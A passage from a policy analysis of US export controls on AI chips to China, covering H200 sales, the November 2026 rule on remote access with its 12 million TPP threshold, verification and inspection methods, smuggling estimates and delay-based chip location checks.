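That figure does not fit easily with the others. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all 600,000 arrived within about four months. At $27,000 each, they would cost $16 billion. Yet for the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200. That would pay for about 89,000 H200s. Nvidia may still own most of the stockpile, or the sources may have overstated its size. The company did not respond to Reuters' questions.

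On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia gave no reason. So far, Chinese import policy and then Nvidia's decision have limited H200 sales far more than the 50% cap has.

### Whether the sales serve American interests

The administration mainly argued that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", as Kessler put it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials had apparently concluded that bans since 2022 were pushing Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Selling them the H200 while withholding newer models might slow that effort without giving up the US lead, according to Tom's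 Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

China's response weakens this argument. Its officials were willing to let companies use some H200s to train models, but wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Under that policy, American chips help with the work that Chinese chips are least suited to, while Huawei keeps a large market at home. Supporters can still cite the 3.4 million chips that companies sought to sell as evidence that Chinese buyers would choose Nvidia if their government let them.

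Critics thought the extra computing power was too valuable to sell at all. At a House hearing in January, Mast said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). A week later, his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chip exports, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

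BIS's handling of the licences drew further criticism. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia's top lawyer also told lawmakers in December that the company had passed on comments from Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed licence conditions. The Commerce Department answered that agencies routinely discuss conditions with applicants and that the resulting conditions were rigorous, according to Boursorama's *L'avocat de Nvidia affirme que les géants chinois de la technologie*. Nobody has established whether the department adopted any of the Chinese companies' suggestions.

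Critics worry most about BIS extending the formula to newer chips. The H200 cap is nearly static because American demand has shifted to those chips, and CNAS accepts that the US lead would widen if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling each year. A cap on a current chip would rise with every large American order. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that applying the 50% formula to the GB300 could allow China to buy 2.5 million of them in 2027, increasing the computing power it installs that year by over 1,000%. Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

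## The November 2026 rule on remote access: limiting who uses the chips

Nvidia cannot sell B300s to Chinese companies, but until November 2026 a company in Shanghai could generally rent them in Malaysia. A cap on sales to Malaysia does not restrict who rents the chips there. On 19 November BIS began requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries.

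### How the gap opened

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 it began requiring a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether a chip that a Malaysian operator bought and rented to ByteDance was "for" ByteDance, and many companies assumed it was not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review.

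The rentals became important to Chinese developers. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). A quarter of that would be 700,000 H100-equivalents, not far below the number of H200s that the 50% cap allows Nvidia to sell to China, though the two estimates may not refer to the same date.

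BIS could have restricted rentals earlier by attaching conditions to chip licences. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials may have had reasons not to: rentals let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, kept those companies as customers of American suppliers, and left the United States able to cut off access later.

The government was divided over the change. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the company says its business is lawful.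 President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

### The 12 million TPP threshold

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. These are companies with a head office or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

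The threshold is about 750 H100s, or just over three racks of B300s. WilmerHale point out that this is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. But BIS applies the threshold to the capacity that restricted companies rent, not to the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 chips and no such customers can keep buying as before, unless its country requires a licence anyway.

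BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that a network joins into a single pool of computing power. The link can be digital as well as physical. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data as signs that sites are linked. So an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's cluster between two buildings. A customer that rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators is harder to catch, because each operator sees only its own contract.

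BIS also uses an older test, which it says has applied since the 2023 rule. Under this test, BIS considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company rents more than half of a data centre's total computing power. The table shows how the two tests work together when a data centre's only restricted customer is one Chinese company.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Share of the centre | Which test it meets |
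|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 760 | 12.0 million | 7.6% | New threshold |
| 1,000 | 400 | 6.3 million | 40% | Neither |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | Older 50% test |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 80% | Both |

The older test mostly affects small data centres that serve one Chinese customer, while the new threshold affects large ones that serve many kinds of customer. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. A 49% share of capacity passes the older test but exceeds the new threshold in any centre with more than about 1,550 H100s.

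Data centres in the United States are exempt from both tests because their chips have not left the country. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that Chinese companies probably rent chips there too, but prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

### A data centre just above the threshold

Suppose a German operator has 10,000 H100s at two sites, in Frankfurt and Munich, and shares work between them. It rents 400 chips in Frankfurt and 360 in Munich to the German subsidiary of a Chinese software company:

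(400 + 360) × 15,832 = 12,032,320 TPP

Neither site reaches 12 million on its own, but because they are linked, BIS counts both, and the total is 0.3% over the limit.

A server maker now wants to deliver 1,000 B300s to Frankfurt, where a German hospital group will rent all of them. The server maker needs a licence because BIS considers the data centre receiving the chips as well as the customer using them. A contract for less than 8% of the operator's capacity can therefore delay the rest of its expansion.

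The operator can easily remove the need for a licence by taking three chips back from the Chinese customer. The total then falls to 11,984,824 TPP, and the server maker can ship without one. BIS should therefore expect many contracts for slightly fewer than 758 H100s.

Lawyers describe the count differently. WilmerHale describe it as the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which implies one total for all of them. Katten refer to the amount provided to "a" restricted company, and advise operators to track each customer group against the threshold. If the German operator had two unrelated Chinese customers with 700 H100s each, it would be far over the limit on the first reading and under it on the second.

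### What suppliers have to ask

Exporters have long had to investigate warning signs about their own customers, and they must now also find out about their customers' customers. BIS expects a chip or server supplier to obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. The supplier must be able to show this information to BIS.

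If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships. Suppliers therefore gain no advantage by not asking, but the rule also affects operators who honestly don't know. A colocation company, for example, rents out floor space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, and may not know who uses them.

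The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a customer with no Chinese owners trains models for a Chinese company. Supplying a Chinese company with finished models can also trigger the licence requirement, according to Holland & Knight. A server maker in Taiwan would then have to find out what the operator of a data centre in Norway knows about the clients of a start-up in London.

The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre with no restricted customers later signs a large contract with a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, which needs its own licence. Whoever holds the chips must apply for it, even if a previous owner imported them. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this in writing. Foreign server makers who know of a prohibited use cannot rely on the usual exemption for products that contain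 only a small share of American parts.

BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out. Katten advise companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it, because it seems to contradict the preamble, where BIS says that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

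### Contracts that already exist

Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer. BIS has also not published the factors it will consider, so an operator in Johor with a large Chinese customer can't judge whether to apply or start looking for a new tenant.

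Operators who meet the older 50% test are in a worse position, because BIS maintains that they have needed a licence since 2023. It urges companies that violated the requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the control existed all along without anyone noticing. The companies can reply that BIS had twice advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before reporting a violation.

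It is also uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to do all of this. BIS has well-established authority over shipments of chips and can ask what a shipment is for. Requiring a foreign company to get a licence for a service it provides with chips it already owns is a broader claim of authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it explicit power over cloud access, which suggests that officials once thought they needed that power. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

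### Licences for five more countries

BIS also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is, because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. It will decide case by case, considering how good the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. The Commerce Department has also raised the possibility of import restrictions and blacklisting for countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

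Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what these reports contain: the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

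The licences and monthly reports together should give BIS a record of every legal shipment of advanced chips to these five countries. BIS has set no quota for any of them, but it could now work out how much computing power each one imports. The reports will contain less information about who rents the chips. American operators are exempt only from the country requirement, so if Microsoft rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company from a data centre in Malaysia, suppliers would still need a licence to send Microsoft more chips.

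### Malaysia's own disclosure plans

Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are in operation. A week before the American rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a plan to make operators disclose their locations, their main customers, their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027. Operators will have to declare GPUs only if the chips are under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

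For now the ministry has little of this information. It told reporters in late November that operators had not yet given it details of their customers in China. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's Malaysian buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. BIS plans to judge Malaysian applications partly by how well the country enforces controls, but Malaysia depends on Washington for the basic facts it needs to enforce them.

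The two governments also have different aims. Malaysia wants the chips it imports to stay in the country, and renting them to a Chinese customer doesn't conflict with that. Johari at first saw no grounds to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the company bought GPUs for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". By 24 November his ministry was checking the company with other agencies.

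Electricity figures would help expose a data centre that imported thousands of chips but uses hardly any power, though they can't show exactly how many chips a site holds. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but either may draw less in practice, and cooling, memory and networking add amounts that vary from site to site. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* concludes that the authorities would need physical inventories or a way to track individual chips. Johari has not said whether operators will have to declare models and serial numbers.

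### Reactions in the region and the industry

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" while talks with Washington continued, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government also promised to tell data centres not to host or serve companies in the region that the United States had just blacklisted, including several Megaspeed affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

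The expected economic damage is small. In the worst case that the Malaysian bank CIMB considered, data centres would suffer six months of disruption and developers would postpone a quarter of current construction. This would lower Malaysia's GDP growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

The losses would fall unevenly. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift towards American cloud companies, which can import chips without a licence, and away from operators with Chinese customers. Malaysian builders should be largely safe, since they work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A Malaysian cloud company is in a weaker position because it has to apply for each shipment and wait, while an American competitor in the same industrial park only has to make sure its supplier files a report.

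BIS is taking comments until January 2027, so it may still revise the rule.

### Checking who rents the chips, and for what

A limit on rentals depends on good information about customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), published in August 2026, three months before BIS acted, rates four ways to verify end users and end uses. Avellar and Grunewald thought limits on cloud access might come later, so their proposals are now more urgent than they expected.

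| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Independent audits of those checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of the capacity a cloud provider has supplied | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

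A medium rating means a method gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. A low rating means an adversary with moderate resources could defeat the method alone. None of the four has a high rating, although three of the researchers' six methods for verifying a chip's location do. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results.

In an enhanced customer check, the seller collects the customer's registration, owners and their shareholdings, directors' names, facility addresses and intended use of the chips. It then screens them against US blacklists, normally with commercial software that searches company filings for hidden links. The software can miss links that its data doesn't show, and a Chinese buyer can defeat it by putting enough companies between itself and the contract. A check before export also doesn't cover customers who arrive later. Since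 BIS's rule covers later changes of use, data centres will have to repeat the check whenever they sign or enlarge a contract.

**Audits of the checks.** An outside auditor can confirm that a supplier did these checks and did not avoid awkward questions. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit auditors and build an online system to compare their reports with licences and shipping records. The system could then flag a customer who had received thousands of chips but for whom nobody had filed a report. BIS currently has no such accreditation scheme. Even with an audit, an auditor who sees the same false ownership documents as the supplier will probably reach the same conclusion.

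**Declared use and line of business.** An auditor compares customers' declared use of the chips with public evidence of their line of business. A small biology laboratory that rents an enormous cluster, for example, should attract questions. The method costs little, but anyone who can set up a front company can describe it as an AI developer, for which heavy use of chips is normal. The researchers recommend it mainly for countries with a low risk of diversion, or alongside other methods.

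**Audits of cloud capacity.** These come closest to measuring what BIS now limits. The provider compiles its records of which chips it allocated to whom, along with bills and usage data, and calculates each customer's total computation:

computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A customer that rents 700 H100s, just under the threshold, and runs them for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a tenth of the 10^26 that the AI Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models. The threshold therefore allows substantial work, but not training a model of that size within a year.

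BIS limits capacity, not total computation. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 50 days does about as much computation as one that rents 137 for a year, but only the first exceeds 12 million TPP. For this rule, an auditor could skip most of the formula and look for the largest number of chips that restricted companies had at any one time. Allocation records should show that if the operator has kept them honestly and identified its customers correctly.

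An audit of a single provider would miss a customer that spreads its work over several. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. They would then have to tell competitors something about their clients, and many Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements that may not allow it.

### What the records don't show

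All four methods deal with identities and quantities. None of them reveals what a customer is using the chips for, such as what model it is training, on what data, or who will receive the result. For example, bills might show that a company in Singapore used 5,000 chips for three months, but they would look the same whether it was training its own model or one for a client in Beijing. BIS's rule treats those two cases very differently.

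The exception for recommender systems depends on this kind of information. A Chinese social media company can qualify for any number of chips if it uses them only to rank videos. If it also trained a language model on them at night, the allocation records would list the same customer, chips and hours. Power use might differ, but an auditor would have to know what is normal for recommender work on that cluster to notice.

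Some of the most dangerous uses may also need little computing power. Avellar and Grunewald cite developing weapons of mass destruction as an example, and warn that a determined group might get enough chips at home or from smugglers. A customer with 50 H100s would fall below a tenth of BIS's threshold, and auditors who concentrate on large accounts would have no reason to examine it.

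## Inspections and records: checking that the chips are on site

BIS's licences state how many chips a campus may receive, but checking that the chips are there requires comparing records with a count at the site. Press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives both figures for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove diversion, since chips can be in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody visited.

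Avellar and Grunewald rate five ways to make this comparison without electronic location checks. A high rating means even a well-resourced buyer with links to a state would find the method hard to evade. Avellar and Grunewald give no dollar costs for these methods, so the table lists the main burdens instead.

| Method | What it can show | Main burden | Access required | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
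| Tracing export documents | The shipment went where the licence allowed | Collecting records from several companies | Not invasive | Low |
| Visiting the site | The sampled chips were there that day | Travel and skilled staff | Invasive | High |
| Fixed cameras | Whether anyone moves the equipment in view | Installing secure cameras | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | The sampled chips appear to be there that day | Staff time at both ends | Relatively invasive | Medium |
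| Request to return a named chip | The chip was close to its declared site | A registry, plus storage and trained staff at embassies | Relatively invasive | High |

### Tracing the documents

An auditor starts with a random sample of exported chips and traces each one through the paperwork from the manufacturer to the data centre. The licence, purchase order, invoice, export filing and buyer's statement of intended use should all list the same companies, quantities and destination. The auditor then compares them with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (which describes the cargo and names the parties), and the warehouse receipts. If the invoice is for 1,000 chips and the warehouse signed for 900, someone has to explain the difference. BIS has the authority to do these reviews, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does them.

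Chips become harder to trace with each resale. Some data centres buy from Nvidia or from a server maker such as Dell, while others buy from small resellers that get their stock through a distributor. A foreign reseller is bound by the EAR, but an American auditor cannot easily inspect its books. Nvidia is not liable for a reseller's actions unless Nvidia knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document tracing mainly for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. This would leave out much of the problem because, according to Epoch AI, the known diversion cases all went through middlemen.

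The official records also have a gap. Exporters file shipment details with the US government when goods leave the United States, so a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi would normally produce no filing.

Companies can also forge documents, so the low rating seems fair. The paperwork is mainly useful because it gives inspectors a list to take with them.

### Visiting the site

Before a visit, the operator sends the inspectors its licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet them. On site, the inspectors pick a random sample from the inventory, find those chips and check their serial numbers. They also compare the sample with the operator's equipment database and take photographs marked with the time and place. Their report goes into a BIS database, where officials can consult it when the operator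 next applies for a licence.

BIS often lacks a good inventory to check against. Its licensing and export records do not show what is on site now. The EAR's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although the validated end user programme that BIS abolished did. An inspector without a list can still notice a gross mismatch, such as a building too small for the chips it supposedly contains.

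Inspectors can also confirm only that the chips are on site on the day they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests continuous camera surveillance and perimeter controls where inspectors cannot visit often enough to notice chips being removed.

Nuclear inspectors learned that they could miss secret activity if they checked only declared sites. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on checking individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It now considers a wide range of information about each country. An inspector in Abu Dhabi could likewise account for every chip on the declared campus but miss others stored in a warehouse elsewhere.

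### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to read 500,000 serial numbers. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing and the inspectors look for *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2% of the chips are missing, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^150). The table gives the sample size needed for the same chance when a different share is missing.

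| Share of chips missing | Chips missing from a campus of 500,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 25,000 | 59 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 149 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 500 | About 3,000 |

The sample size needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips is almost the same for any large campus, but that percentage represents more chips on a larger one. On a campus of 500,000 B300s, 2% is 10,000 chips, with a combined TPP 45 times the 12 million at which BIS now restricts rentals to Chinese companies. If only 223 B300s were missing, just enough to exceed that threshold, a sample of 150 would detect the shortfall about 6% of the time.

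Inspectors also have to select the chips they check from across the whole campus. Checking two full racks of 72 covers 144 chips, but if the missing 2% were removed as whole racks, that check has only a 4% chance of finding any missing. Looking for one chip in each of 150 randomly chosen racks brings the chance back to 95%.

The arithmetic holds only if the list of chips that should be on site is complete. Inspectors must pick chips from that list and then look for them, because any chip they pick from a rack is obviously there. To check a quota, they should also pick chips from the racks and look them up on the list, which would reveal any the operator never declared.

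The list of serial numbers also has to be current. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. If an honest operator did not record such replacements, a sample of 150 chips taken a year after delivery would contain at least one mismatch about half the time. A single wrong serial number therefore justifies further questions but does not prove smuggling.

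Finally, the calculation assumes that there is a genuine chip behind every label.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a California server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme included deceiving a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that had already gone to China.

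One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the court is due to sentence him in September 2027 and that the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang is still a fugitive. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that the company had received a grand jury subpoena (Fortune (2026)). The company is not a defendant.

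A matching serial number proves only that the label is on site. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should also confirm that the equipment works, look for signs of tampering, and check the identity of everyone who meets them against the names they received in advance. For stronger proof, inspectors can have a chip switched on and verify its identity cryptographically, though this takes longer. Site visits probably deserve their high rating only if inspectors take these precautions.

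Inspectors can also learn a good deal about a buyer before a visit. According to a passage from the case that Epoch AI quotes, the company that received the servers could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying. Comparing its orders with its floor space and electricity supply would have given grounds for suspicion. BIS put a hold on shipments to that buyer long before the indictment became public.

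### Inspecting by video

To save the cost of travel, an operator can let BIS or an auditor watch the server rooms through fixed cameras over an encrypted connection. The IAEA monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Each camera at a data centre should be in view of another, so that any interference with it is recorded. Each should also carry a digital certificate, so that the auditor can tell which device the pictures come from.

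Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, read out a serial number or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. These unpredictable requests matter because AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so an auditor who only watches could be looking at a fake data centre.

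Avellar and Grunewald give both versions a medium rating and consider them most useful for following up on a visit or a warning sign. An auditor on a video call can't handle the equipment, and the Super Micro case suggests that handling it is an important part of an inspection. Suitable cameras may also be hard to find. The IAEA's models are not on sale to data centres, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial alternative they found records its location and the time in the video.

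### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also pick a chip's serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that the chip was genuine and match it to the export records, and BIS would then return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit. No export control agency does this yet.

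The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Meeting it is weaker evidence in Malaysia, a few hours' flight from southern China, than in Brazil. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest requiring an established courier such as DHL, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. The sampling arithmetic for visits also applies to returned chips. A single chip is very little evidence about the other 499,999, but returning 150 would give as much assurance as a visit that checked 150.

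Operators should be able to tolerate an occasional request for a chip, because they already replace faulty ones and BIS could lend them replacements from a reserve stock. But the failure study covered A100s and H100s, and in newer rack systems such as the GB300, several processors share a board, so a request for one chip could mean removing several.

The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a substitute chip, so Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS would also need a registry of serial numbers and owners to choose chips from, and it doesn't have one.

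### BIS's capacity to inspect

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026). In fiscal year 2024 its officers carried out just over 1,400 end-user checks in 60 countries, for all kinds of controlled products. That is about 127 checks per officer, or one every two working days. Visiting each of Malaysia's 55 working data centres once a quarter would take 220 checks a year, nearly the workload of two officers. A large campus also probably takes longer to inspect than most buyers' premises.

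The number of officers may have grown since. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted 30 (Axios, 2025), and according to a commentary published by Mondaq, the agency's 2027 budget request would raise the number from 25 to over 65. The 25 may include posts that BIS has funded but not yet filled.

BIS had a budget of $235 million in fiscal year 2026 and asked for $450 million for 2027, according to another summary from Mondaq. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call (2026)). Past results support this, although fines do not recover the chips. The enforcement arm cost $87 million in 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

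Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would leave BIS short of resources, partly because its technology is outdated. In 2025 GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

### A chip registry and private auditors

In a registry, every owner would record the serial numbers and location of its chips and update the entry after a sale or move. Scher and Thiergart (2024) knew of no central tracking of existing chips, but thought that governments could set up a registry within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), and seven included a registry of chip locations.

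New chips would be much easier to register than old ones, because the few manufacturers could report each one as it leaves the factory. For chips already in use, a government would depend on owners coming forward. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner from public sources, but could place only 15% of them in a particular facility. Epoch AI had looked only for large facilities. Satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

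Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors, who could trace documents, inspect sites and run video sessions as well as review customer checks. This would help make up for BIS's lack of staff. BIS would set the standards, review the riskiest cases and investigate possible violations. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China is a small precedent, since independent laboratories test the chips before export.

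An auditor who depends on operators for business has a reason to overlook problems. BIS could counter this by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their inspections. Auditors would also need permission to enter data centres in Johor or Abu Dhabi. BIS can demand access as a condition of an export licence, but the approved buyers in the UAE no longer need licences, so it would have to get their consent another way.

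### How many chips smugglers have diverted

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power, and more than five times what BIS approved for G42 that November. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

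Epoch reached this number in two ways. One starts from the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of these, though Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch then discounted the total for exaggerated claims and scaled it up to include undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The scaling is the weakest step because it depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess for that share was about a quarter, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

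The other method multiplies the number of dealers in banned chips in China by the amount each might sell. It gave a median of 700,000.

Earlier estimates are similar. For 2024, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) put the number of smuggled chips between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. A ChinaTalk analyst later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS one and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting dealers.

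Customs data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs categories do not clearly separate AI servers from other servers. Individual shipments are much harder to find. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched trade records for restricted Nvidia chips diverted to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of that gap.

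## Location checks built into the chips

BIS can inspect only a few data centres at a time, often without a complete list of the chips that should be there. Researchers and members of Congress have therefore proposed checking chips over the network. The leading method is delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Nvidia now has software that works partly this way, and Congress is close to requiring location or inventory checks on exported AI chips.

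### How a delay limits distance

Advanced AI chips already contain a unique cryptographic key, which lets a chip prove its identity to other computers. A location check uses that key in four steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server verifies the signature, which shows which chip replied. Because the number is new, nobody could have recorded the reply earlier.
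4. The server measures the round-trip time and calculates how far away the chip could be.

The calculation is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the absolute limit is 1,500 kilometres.

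A server in Singapore can send a challenge to a chip that should be in Malaysia and time the reply. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. A valid reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen.

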